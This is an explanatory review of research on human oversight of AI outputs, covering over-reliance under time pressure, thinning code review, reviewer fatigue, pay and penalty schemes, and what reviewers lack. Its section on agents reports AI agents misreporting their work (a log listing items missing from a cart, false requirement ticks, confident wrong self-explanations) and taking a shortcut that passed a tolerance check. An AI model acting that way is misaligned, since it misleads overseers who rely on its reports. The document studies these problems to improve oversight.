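Time pressure made no clear difference to over-reliance in Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Among those who saw the AI system's answer first, over-reliance was 51 per cent without timers and 56 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference may have been small because participants kept hurrying after the timers disappeared.

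Time pressure can even reduce reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw the AI system's recommendation. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. This may be because hurried people tend to keep the answer they already have. If so, time pressure should increase reliance on the AI system when its answer comes first.

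These participants were lay people solving puzzles. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. In each round they judged half the images under a time limit.

The AI system improved the experts' performance overall and reduced the effect of the time limit. But in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert whose own initial answer was right changed to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but the final estimates were further from the truth when the reversals happened under time pressure. The experts gave the AI system's estimate more weight when they were short of time, though still slightly less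 than their own earlier estimate. More experienced experts relied on the AI system less.

The finding about frequency is fairly weak evidence that time pressure doesn't matter. The experts made 280 estimates with AI help under each time condition, so a rate of 7 per cent means at most about 20 reversals in each. If time pressure had raised the number from 20 to 28, the experiment could easily have missed the increase.

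Earlier results also conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended more on automation under time pressure and another in which they depended on it less. The evidence suggests that time pressure often increases reliance on an answer the AI has already given, but the size of the effect varies with the task, and in some tasks it may be absent or reversed.

### A company that doubled its output

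The experiments lasted minutes, whereas *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product.

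The company reached the target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and the company's total volume rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
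|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total tripled while the share fell from 39 to 21 per cent, so reviewers as a group commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Reviewers therefore seem to have done about the same amount of detailed reviewing and approved most of the extra work without comment.

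A reviewer who approves silently may have read carefully and found nothing to mention, so the figures don't measure how many reviewers had disengaged. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company had labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review, received about 9 per cent more human comments, and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to completion. The large number of pull requests therefore seems a better explanation for the thinner review than special trust in AI-written code.

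The company dealt with the queue mainly by letting work bypass human reviewers. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took more than about 63 hours from the first piece of work to completion. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered because fewer pull requests entered the slow queue.

Results from public code projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, reports that pull requests with traceable AI use were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. Human comments per thousand lines also declined. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found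 that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments on average than those written by people, even though they were merged faster.

### Reading flat merge and revert rates

He and colleagues found little change in two common signs of quality. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that developers merge into the product, fell from 91 to 85 per cent. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests.

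A steady merge rate means that most of the extra work went into the product instead of piling up or being abandoned. It's poor evidence of how carefully people reviewed that work, because careless reviewers merge nearly everything, and so do careful reviewers when the code is good.

Reverts are more informative because they happen after the review. If reviewers had suddenly let through many changes that visibly broke the product, engineers would probably have undone more of them. He and colleagues reasonably take the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also found that within a week of merging an AI-authored pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But these authors were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general.

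Neither result measures the reviewers' detection rate. The number of reverts depends on how many changes are defective, how many of those the reviewers miss, and how many of the missed ones engineers later notice and revert. Suppose 10 per cent of proposed changes are defective and reviewers catch half of them. Later, with better AI systems, only 6.25 per cent are defective, but hurried reviewers catch only a fifth of them. In both periods, five defective changes get through for every 100 proposed. If engineers revert one in ten of those, the number of reverts stays the same even though the detection rate has fallen from 50 to 20 per cent.

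Engineers may also repair a defect with an ordinary bug fix, or not discover it for years. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times by He and colleagues' estimate, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the data don't distinguish old bugs from new ones. To measure review quality directly, the company would need to recheck a sample of approved changes or plant known errors.

### Fatigue from checking

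In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang describe a similar imbalance in organisations that use AI to write reports and proposals. Someone with little expertise can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then needs hours to correct it. Tate and Yang say the reviewer's share of the total effort has risen from about 20 per cent to more than 80 per cent. These percentages are best read as a rough impression, because the article is a commentary based on an industry panel and conversations with organisations.

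A reviewer's share of the effort can rise even if each report takes no longer to review. If writing a report once took eight hours and reviewing it took two, the reviewer did 20 per cent of the work. If writing now takes half an hour and reviewing still takes two hours, the reviewer does 80 per cent. In this example, the reviewer's extra work comes entirely from volume, because the writer can now produce 16 reports in the time that one used to take.

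According to Tate and Yang, reviewers who can't keep up sometimes have to "let it go". They also report burnout and high turnover among experts. If an organisation replaces those who leave with junior staff who trust AI-generated text more and approve it faster, the backlog may shrink while review quality declines.

Other reviewers respond by working harder. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), a practitioner who was accountable for AI results described having to read them line by line, and feeling that they ought to do more because AI made more possible. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed engineers for about six months, reports both responses. One engineer said they had become less cautious and did less fact-checking than at the start, while another said they were spending more time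 checking whether the code was correct, secure and maintainable.

Checking AI output can be tiring even when AI makes the task easier overall. *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of a conference paper by Guangrui Fan and colleagues, describes a controlled experiment in which 60 participants worked on three Python programming tasks. They used the same language model through different interfaces, or had no AI help. AI help reduced workload, sped up the work and made the code more correct. Yet stress and fatigue rose over successive tasks, and an index of "verification load" statistically accounted for part of the increase.

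The index combined signs such as failed runs, time until the code first compiled, rewritten code, pauses and switches between activities. These may reflect the difficulty of the task as well as the effort of checking, so the result doesn't prove that checking caused the fatigue. The experiment took place mostly in a single session, which is too short to show whether months of such work wear people down.

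*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased developers' workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of the size of the code or their experience. The paper explains that they still had to understand the code, but also had to manage the exchange with the AI system and compare its answers with their own understanding. This result differs from Fan and colleagues', perhaps because AI can take over much of the work of writing code, while a person who needs to understand code must still work through it themselves.

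### How to use too little time

A clerk with 420 minutes to review 600 letters cannot check most of them carefully. The clerk can still choose to check a few carefully or skim them all.

At four minutes each, the clerk can carefully check 105 letters, or 17.5 per cent of the total. If the clerk picks them at random, they will contain 17.5 per cent of the errors on average. Suppose a careful check catches 70 per cent of the errors in those letters. The clerk then finds 0.175 × 0.70 = 12.25 per cent of all errors. Skimming every letter for 42 seconds finds more errors only if it catches more than 12.25 per cent of them.

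Whether skimming every letter finds more errors than random checks depends on the kind of error. If a third of the errors are garbled sentences and a skim catches 90 per cent of those, skimming finds 30 per cent of all errors, far more than random checks would. If all the errors are wrong amounts in well-written letters, skimming without opening the files finds none. Random checks also give the office a rough estimate of how many letters are wrong, including those with errors that a skim can't reveal.

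The clerk can also combine the two methods. Checking 60 letters carefully takes 240 minutes and leaves 20 seconds for each of the other 540. The careful checks find 7 per cent of all errors. If the 20-second skims catch one in ten of the errors in those 540 letters, they find another 9 per cent, for a total of 16 per cent.

Choosing letters by risk can make a much bigger difference. The table assumes that the clerk again checks 105 letters and catches 70 per cent of the errors in them.

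| How the clerk chooses the letters | Share of all errors in the chosen letters | Share of all errors found |
|---|---|---|
| By a misleading sign of risk | 10% | 7% |
| At random | 17.5% | 12.25% |
| By a weak but useful sign | 30% | 21% |
| By a good sign | 50% | 35% |

If reviewers use a good sign of risk to choose which outputs to check, skimming would have to catch more than 35 per cent of errors to do better. But choosing by a misleading sign, such as awkward prose when most errors are in the amounts, is worse than choosing at random.

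Sorting the letters also takes time unless software does it. If the clerk spends ten seconds judging each letter's risk, sorting takes 100 minutes and leaves time for 80 careful checks. Sorting is worthwhile only if those 80 letters contain more than 17.5 per cent of the errors. Since 80 random letters would contain 13.3 per cent, even a fairly crude sign of risk could be enough.

The office may also want to keep some random checks, and to check large repayments even if they are no more likely to be wrong, because mistakes in them do more harm.

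He et al. recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and monitoring which code people no longer review. In the benefits office, this would make the manager responsible for the 495 letters that nobody checks carefully. Otherwise a tired clerk decides alone which letters to pass without a careful check, and the signatures hide that decision.

### Does more time restore attention?

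A clerk who is used to 42 seconds per letter may keep to that pace even when the office allows four minutes. Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment suggests that such habits can form quickly. Participants who started without timers worked faster in their second untimed block than in their first, after experiencing time pressure in between. Swaroop and colleagues think people learned to do the task quickly and kept doing so, even if it made them less accurate.

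A comparison of the two experiments fits this explanation. Among people who saw the AI system's answer first, those who never had timers took 76 seconds per puzzle on average. Those who alternated between blocks with and without timers took 48 seconds in the blocks without them. However, practice may account for some of the speed, and the alternating blocks lasted only five minutes, which may have felt rushed even without a timer on the screen.

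Extra time helps in some cases. Swaroop and colleagues cite research by Rastogi and others in which people with more time were less likely to stay anchored to the AI system's answer and used their own knowledge more. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people who never saw a timer over-relied less than those who did, but they still followed 41 per cent of the inferior or wrong recommendations.

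More time therefore seems to let reviewers pay attention more reliably than it gets disengaged reviewers to start again. A manager who lifts a time limit may also need to tell reviewers that slower work is now acceptable, and then check whether they open more files. The source of the extra time also matters. If the clerk stays until eight in the evening, they can spend longer on each letter, but they will be more tired. Giving the clerk fewer letters would leave time both to check them and to rest.

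## Pay, bonuses and penalties

Reviewers who have enough time to check carefully still need a reason to do so, and money is the reason employers can most easily provide. How well it works depends largely on what they pay for.

### What each kind of pay rewards

| Form of pay | What it rewards | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | Working well enough to keep the job | Little reason to do more than a manager can see |
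| Pay per letter | Speed | A careful check costs the clerk income |
| Bonus for accuracy | Letters that go out right, whoever got them right | Much of the money pays for the AI system's work |
| Bonus per error found | Catching errors | Doubtful objections, unless someone confirms them |
| Penalty per missed error | Avoiding errors that somebody later notices | Objections whenever the clerk is in doubt |

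A clerk on a fixed wage earns the same whether they check letters or sign them unread. A higher wage gives the clerk more to lose, but this matters only if someone is likely to notice missed errors and dismiss the clerk for them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which higher fixed pay did not consistently improve the quality of data labelling, a job that increasingly consists of correcting an AI system's suggestions.

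Paying clerks per letter can make disengagement worse. If the office pays €0.50 for each signed letter, a clerk who signs 600 in a day earns €300, while one who spends four minutes on each signs 105 and earns €52.50.

### Experiments with accuracy bonuses

Beck and colleagues tested an accuracy bonus on 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Participants looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

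Every participant earned £1.95 for the task. Just before starting, half also learned that the most accurate 10 per cent would receive another £0.75. This offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) offered a much larger bonus. Its participants, also from Prolific, judged whether sentences written by Google's AI model Gemini were factually accurate. Those who rated at least six sentences and got at least 80 per cent of them right earned a bonus equal to their hourly rate. Some worked alone, some had an AI assistant that showed them search results and quotations, and some also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict.

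The researchers analysed the 280 sentences about which the assistant was least confident. Among people who worked alone, accuracy was 67.3 per cent without the bonus and 68.9 per cent with it. Among those who saw only search results and quotations, it fell from 73.3 per cent without the bonus to 72.4 per cent with it. Accuracy was also slightly lower with the bonus among those who saw the verdict. All these differences could easily be due to chance.

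The bonus didn't reduce over-reliance either. When the assistant's verdict was wrong, people who saw it did worse than people who worked alone, whether or not they could earn a bonus.

The one apparent benefit was among people who worked alone, whose accuracy on the sentences that the assistant got wrong rose from 61.4 per cent without the bonus to 67.1 per cent with it. They never saw the assistant's verdict, so they can't have become less reliant on it. Jain and colleagues suggest that the bonus helped with harder sentences, since people working alone also found the sentences that the assistant got wrong more difficult. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049) and is one of many comparisons, so it may be due to chance. The overall figures also imply that accuracy on the remaining sentences fell by about one percentage point.

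Money did have an effect in other experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who explain over-reliance as a strategic choice, found that people relied less on wrong AI answers when good performance paid more. Beck and colleagues report that studies of online work also disagree. One found that performance pay increased engagement, and two found no effect.

### Why a bonus might not work

One possible explanation is that the bonus was too small. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, it was worth an average of 7.5p (a tenth of £0.75) to each participant who could earn it, less than 4 per cent of the basic payment. Participants spent about nine minutes on the ten tables. If someone could have doubled their chance of winning by spending another nine minutes, the extra work would have earned them about 50p an hour.

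This explanation doesn't fit Jain and colleagues' bonus, which could double a participant's pay for an hour and which participants had a realistic chance of earning. Someone who is right 67 per cent of the time and rates 14 sentences, roughly an hour's work, has about an 11 per cent chance of getting at least 80 per cent right. If extra effort raised their accuracy to 77 per cent, the chance would be about 34 per cent. The real chances were probably higher, because participants also rated some easier sentences.

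Participants seem to have responded to this bonus, since those who could earn one took longer over each sentence. The extra time didn't make them noticeably more accurate, which suggests they lacked skill more than motivation. Practice may have helped more than the bonus. In a later round with people from the same pool, who had more experience of such tasks, those working alone got 74.1 per cent of the 280 sentences right, compared with 67.3 per cent in the earlier round, though the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

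Difficulty also mattered in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures, such as those with confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. A bonus can't help people much if they don't understand the rules. But difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because participants also missed about a fifth of the easier errors, which more care should have helped them catch.

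Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best. Some wrote to the researchers to say they found the task motivating in itself, and many spent longer on each table than expected.

Another result of the experiment makes this less convincing. Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong than the other half and missed more of the errors. If all the participants had been doing their best, a few seconds of extra work should not have mattered. Perhaps the extra work had more influence than the bonus because it was certain and immediate, unlike the bonus.

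However, requiring a correction did not reduce accuracy, which was 68 per cent with the requirement and 66 per cent without it. A fuller statistical analysis found no difference. Participants who had to enter the correct value missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Some of them may have found, while looking for the right value, that the AI's figure was correct. In a benefits office, the requirement could still lead to worse outcomes, because a missed error usually does more harm than a needless objection. Where this is a problem, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct them.

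These experiments don't establish when money works. It plausibly helps when people can find the errors by trying harder and expect to earn noticeably more for finding them. Payment might also displace other reasons for checking carefully, particularly among volunteers.

### How large a bonus must be when errors are rare

More than half of the scored figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment were wrong, so a check was quite likely to pay off. In most offices, errors are much rarer. According to the choice rule, a check is worthwhile for the clerk only if p × d × B is greater than c. If B is a bonus for each error found, it must therefore be at least

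c / (p × d).

Suppose that checking a letter takes effort that the clerk values at €0.20, and that a check finds an error, if there is one, 60 per cent of the time. For checking to be worth the clerk's effort, the bonus for each error found must be at least €3.33 if 10 per cent of letters are wrong, and at least €33.33 if 1 per cent are wrong.

The total cost doesn't rise, because the office pays the larger bonus less often. If 100 of 1,000 letters are wrong, the clerk finds 60 errors and earns 60 × €3.33, or about €200. If only 10 are wrong, the clerk finds six and earns 6 × €33.33, which is also about €200. The office pays €0.20 per letter in both cases, which just covers the clerk's effort.

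But the cost of each error caught rises as errors become rarer. If catching an error is worth €20 to the office, paying for the checks makes sense at an error rate of 10 per cent but not at 1 per cent.

### The human-AI contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that as an AI system improves, the total cost of paying people to keep checking it rises. Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

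In Yin and colleagues' model, the employer can't observe the reviewer's effort and pays according to whether the final outputs are right. Let R be the payment for each right output, p the AI system's error rate, q(e) the probability that a reviewer who makes effort e catches an error, and c(e) the cost of that effort. The final output is right with probability 1 − p + p × q(e), so the reviewer chooses e to maximise

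R × [1 − p + p × q(e)] − c(e).

The reviewer makes more effort until the last bit of it costs as much as it earns. At that point R × p × q′(e) = c′(e), where the primes stand for the effect of slightly more effort, and so

R = c′(e) / [p × q′(e)].

If the error rate p falls to a tenth of its previous level, the payment R must be ten times as large to get the same effort. The employer also has to pay R for nearly every output, since nearly every output is right. Total pay therefore grows at least in proportion to 1/p.

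The table applies this to the clerk, who either checks a letter or signs it unread.

| Per letter | 10% of letters wrong | 1% of letters wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed for each right letter | €3.33 | €33.33 |
| Clerk's average pay without checking | €3.00 | €33.00 |
| Clerk's average pay with checking | €3.20 | €33.20 |
| Average pay under a bonus per error found | €0.20 | €0.20 |

At an error rate of 1 per cent, the office pays the clerk €33.20 per letter, but the clerk could earn €33.00 of that without checking anything, so checking adds only €0.20.

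Checking only a sample of letters doesn't solve this problem. If the office verifies one letter in 20, it must pay 20 times as much for each one that proves right, about €667, so the average cost per letter stays the same. Yin and colleagues show that more complicated formulas can't solve it either if pay depends only on accuracy. Their minimum for these formulas rises more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p if the reviewer is neutral towards risk. It doubles when the error rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent and keeps rising without limit as errors become rarer.

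### What makes the total cost rise

The result depends on the employer paying for correct outputs rather than for errors caught. An office that keeps both the AI system's draft and the clerk's version can see what the clerk changed, confirm that the change was right, and pay for it. Paying per error found is harder when nobody keeps the drafts or people disagree about what counts as an improvement.

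The model also assumes that pay can't be negative. Without this limit, the office could pay a modest wage and fine the clerk €33.33 for each wrong letter. The fine would give the clerk the same incentive to check, and the office wouldn't have to pay for the letters the AI system got right.

Even a bonus per error found costs more in total if the clerk dislikes risk. When 1 per cent of letters are wrong, a clerk who carefully checks 105 letters a day finds no errors on slightly more than half of days. Some people would want higher average pay to accept such an irregular income.

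In an extreme case, a bonus might be worth only the square root of its amount to the clerk, so that €100 is worth 10. The bonus must then be about €11 at an error rate of 10 per cent and €1,111 at 1 per cent, and the average cost per letter rises from €0.67 to €6.67. This example exaggerates the effect of risk because it treats each letter as a separate gamble, whereas good and bad days partly even out over a year. The office could reduce the risk further by sharing bonuses among a team, but each clerk would then gain less from their own checks.

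*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds a related conflict of interest in a different model. In this model, the firm wants the worker to put more effort into each project than the worker would choose, even when the worker knows exactly how good the AI system is. Under some conditions, the firm still wants human effort when the worker would have stopped.

### What employers might do instead

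Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, lists three ways firms might respond to the paradox. They may delay adopting better AI, rely on it without human review and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

The third response is often a poor choice. If 10 per cent of letters are wrong and an engaged clerk catches 60 per cent of those, 4 per cent of letters still go out wrong. A system with an error rate of 1 per cent would send out fewer wrong letters even without review. With this clerk, the less reliable system would do better than that only if its error rate were below 2.5 per cent.

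Making checks easier is more promising. Cachon recommends anything that makes inspection faster or easier in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, a write-up of a discussion with him and another researcher. If better software halved the effort of comparing a letter with its file, it would also halve every bonus calculated with the choice rule.

It also helps if the AI system's errors are predictable. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 letters are wrong and nine of those are among 100 letters about shared housing. If the clerk checks only these 100, the bonus needs to be €3.70 per error found. The clerk catches 5.4 errors on average and the office pays €20. If the clerk checked all 1,000 letters, they would catch six errors on average and the office would pay €200.

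### Bonuses for seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose combining pay with seeded errors. The employer makes the AI system give a wrong answer in a known share of tasks and pays a bonus for each of these errors the reviewer corrects. The reviewer's incentive then depends on how often the employer plants errors, even if the AI system rarely makes its own.

If the office plants an error in 5 per cent of letters, the bonus must be at least 0.20 / (0.05 × 0.6), or €6.67. In 1,000 letters, the clerk finds 30 of the 50 planted errors and earns €200. This amount stays the same even if the AI system's own error rate falls from 10 per cent to one in a million. The office must also pay for preparing the planted errors.

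The scheme works only if reviewers can't recognise a seeded error without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI system's outputs or reusing real mistakes that people have corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce but may look artificial. Real mistakes look natural, but the office needs a large enough collection of them.

Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey data and protein data. It needed about 80 per cent less money on the survey data, and about 70 per cent less on the protein data, than the methods they compared it with to reach the same statistical precision. But the reviewers were simulated and responded to money exactly as the model assumes. The model also assumes that reviewers know how often the AI system is wrong and that they catch every error when they make the maximum effort.

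The experiments with real people give reason to doubt this. Jain and colleagues' participants worked more slowly for a bonus without becoming clearly more accurate, and many of Beck and colleagues' participants couldn't recognise certain errors. A bonus for catching seeded errors may still work better than one for overall accuracy, because each catch earns money directly. To find out, researchers would have to pay real reviewers for catching seeded errors in work where other errors are rare.

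### Penalties for missed errors

A penalty is cheap for the employer, but it applies only when someone notices the error. Suppose that 1 per cent of letters are wrong and that a quarter of the wrong letters that go out lead to a complaint. The fine needed to make a check worthwhile is then

0.20 / (0.01 × 0.6 × 0.25) = €133.33.

A clerk who checks all 1,000 letters still misses four of the ten wrong ones, and on average one of those four leads to a complaint. This clerk pays about €133 in fines, compared with about €333 for a clerk who checks nothing. The fines reward checking, but they also punish careful clerks for errors that they couldn't find by checking.

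Few employers would impose such fines. Penalties at work are more often reprimands or lost promotions, but they cause the same problems. Complaints can also mislead reviewers about which errors matter. Claimants are more likely to complain about receiving too little than too much, so a clerk who fears complaints may look mainly for underpayments.

Penalties can also apply to organisations. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh) analyses whether the developers or the operators of AI systems should be liable when false outputs cause harm. In its theoretical model, making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. The best way to assign liability may change as the technology develops.

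Similarly, within an organisation, the threat of blame may prevent some errors if a clerk can respond by checking more carefully. A clerk who has no access to the files can't do this, so the threat only determines who suffers when an error comes to light.

### Having to justify decisions

Employers can also hold reviewers accountable without money, by asking them to explain their decisions. In the department-store and death-penalty experiments on the MODE model, people who expected others to scrutinise their judgments relied less on general impressions or prior views. In the department-store experiment, accountability had this effect only when people had enough time, so it would probably have little effect on a clerk who has 42 seconds per letter.

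Neither experiment involved checking AI outputs, and participants had the information they needed, at least in memory.

A common objection is that reviewers who are blamed for errors but have little power will protect themselves. They may approve everything because objecting causes trouble, or reject far too much so nobody can accuse them of missing an error.

Objecting to every letter and signing every letter can follow from the same calculation. Suppose a clerk can't open the files to check the letters and thinks that 10 per cent of them are wrong. Half of the wrong letters that go out are discovered, and the clerk would pay €20 to avoid the blame for one. Signing a letter then has an expected cost of 0.10 × 0.5 × €20, or €1. The clerk does best to object to every letter if objecting takes effort worth €0.50, but to sign them all if each objection requires a long report that takes effort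 worth €2.

Suppose the manager responds to the unread signatures by tripling the blame. Signing now has an expected cost of €3, so the clerk switches from approving every letter to rejecting every letter. In signal detection terms, the blame has changed the clerk's criterion but not their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right letters from wrong ones.

The objection is strong where reviewers lack the means to check, but it doesn't rule out accountability for those who have the necessary time, files and authority. If an office requires a report only when a clerk objects, approving becomes easier than objecting, as it did when Beck and colleagues required a corrected value. The office could instead ask clerks to explain a random sample of their decisions, including approvals, and to state which entries in the file they compared with the letter. A clerk who had no access to the file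 could then say so, and the manager would know that the problem was not a lack of effort.

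## Missing information

A reviewer may lack four things: the source material, a record of the steps the system took, the system's current error rate, and an agreed standard for what counts as an error. For example, a clerk who can't open the claimant's file will miss wrong amounts however much the office pays for catching them.

Missing information can make errors undetectable, make checking more laborious, or lead reviewers to conclude that checking is pointless. Reviewers disengage when checking is more laborious or seems pointless. Undetectable errors don't cause disengagement by themselves, but they can make checking seem pointless once a reviewer realises that reading the outputs can't reveal them.

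| What the reviewer lacks | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Source material | Errors are undetectable if there is no access, and checks are laborious if access is slow |
| The system's steps | A wrong method can hide behind a plausible result, and reconstructing it takes long |
| The current error rate | Single errors stay detectable, but an outdated good record makes checking seem pointless |
| A standard for errors | Each judgment takes longer, and objections that nobody can settle seem pointless |

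### Source material

Reviewers can often get the source, but only with extra effort. In the earlier example of the choice rule, a check took effort worth 0.20 and was worthwhile if more than 6.7 per cent of letters were wrong. If the file is in a second system with its own login and the effort doubles, the threshold rises to 13.3 per cent. A clerk whose letters are wrong 10 per cent of the time would then no longer have a reason to check them.

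Reviewers may also treat the system's account of its work as proof of what it did. In the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people used Magentic-UI, an AI agent that operates a web browser. One asked it to add side dishes to a pizza order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items, but the shopping cart contained only two.

Another task was to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Half of the participants in those attempts noticed this, but none of them worked out the right answer.

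Having the source doesn't help a reviewer who can't interpret it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, one of whom had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. This developer had read every line and thought the code looked fine, but said, "I'm not a judge of Go". Another developer asked two different agents the same question and trusted the answer more if they agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake.

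### The steps an agent took

A record of the steps matters most when a wrong method can produce a result that looks right. Passi and Singh observed this in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average, so the result fell within the permitted tolerance and the agent would have passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent reached its result.

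Another analysis labelled whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air in each frame of a video. Some programming languages count frames from zero and others from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame. The code still runs and the graph still looks plausible, so a scientist who studies only the graph can miss the error even when paying full attention.

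Even when a complete record exists, few people would have time to read it. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Users often still can't tell from such records why an agent chose a tool, relaxed a constraint or changed its strategy, because the relevant details are scattered across plans, action logs, tool calls and the agent's memory. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute, because its explanation may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

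The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* avoided most of this reading. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. One said that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10 per cent of the time but still sounded confident. Several treated the plan they had agreed with the agent as a reliable guide to what it had done. Others relied on passing tests or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Each correction also meant reviewing the code again, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere while fixing the problem.

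These habits look like a response to the effort of checking, but they may not be disengagement, since the developers mostly gave agents small tasks for which a quick look may have been enough. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and interviews can't measure how many errors the developers missed. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a smaller study that comes closer to observing disengagement. Its four software engineers became less engaged as a task progressed and overlooked details of the assistant's output.

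### Explanations and agreement

Replacing a long record with a short explanation seems convenient but may not help reviewers catch errors. In a controlled experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI system's answers, including wrong ones, so greater agreement did not show that people had become better at judging the answers. Inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce over-reliance, but only if the reader noticed them, and a wrong explanation may be consistent.

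This fits the cost-benefit account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, since the clerk still has to open the file even with a paragraph on why the claimant is entitled to €640.

The second study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. Twelve people judged finished answers, two thirds of which were wrong.

| Form of summary | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Average time on wrong answers |
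|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Text with citations | 52% | 294 seconds |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds |

Each form came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. But participants' comments suggest that the flowchart did badly because it outlined the agent's steps without showing whether the agent had carried them out well. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

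The researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions and compared it with the agent's ordinary interface. Twelve new participants judged 24 right and 24 wrong answers with each. Accuracy was 77 per cent with the new interface and 73 per cent with the old one. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that accuracy was higher with the new one only because they mistook two fewer right answers for wrong ones.

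Finding an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 with the old one. In terms of the choice rule, the new interface made a successful check about 15 per cent shorter and left the chance of finding an error unchanged. It also made people who accepted a wrong answer more confident in it, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old interface. One reason may be that the new interface showed a green tick whenever the agent recorded that it had met a requirement, even if it had not.

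### Research that confirmed wrong answers

Reviewers can also look for evidence themselves. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to judge an AI model's answers to 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model was right 75 per cent of the time. The freelancers knew only that it was right most of the time.

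For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw the model's answer, revised their estimates, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave final estimates. Half also received research suggestions from the same model.

After their research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But they got 74 per cent of the questions right without the suggestions and 73 per cent with them. Someone who always agreed with the model would have got 75 per cent right without doing the roughly 16 hours of research.

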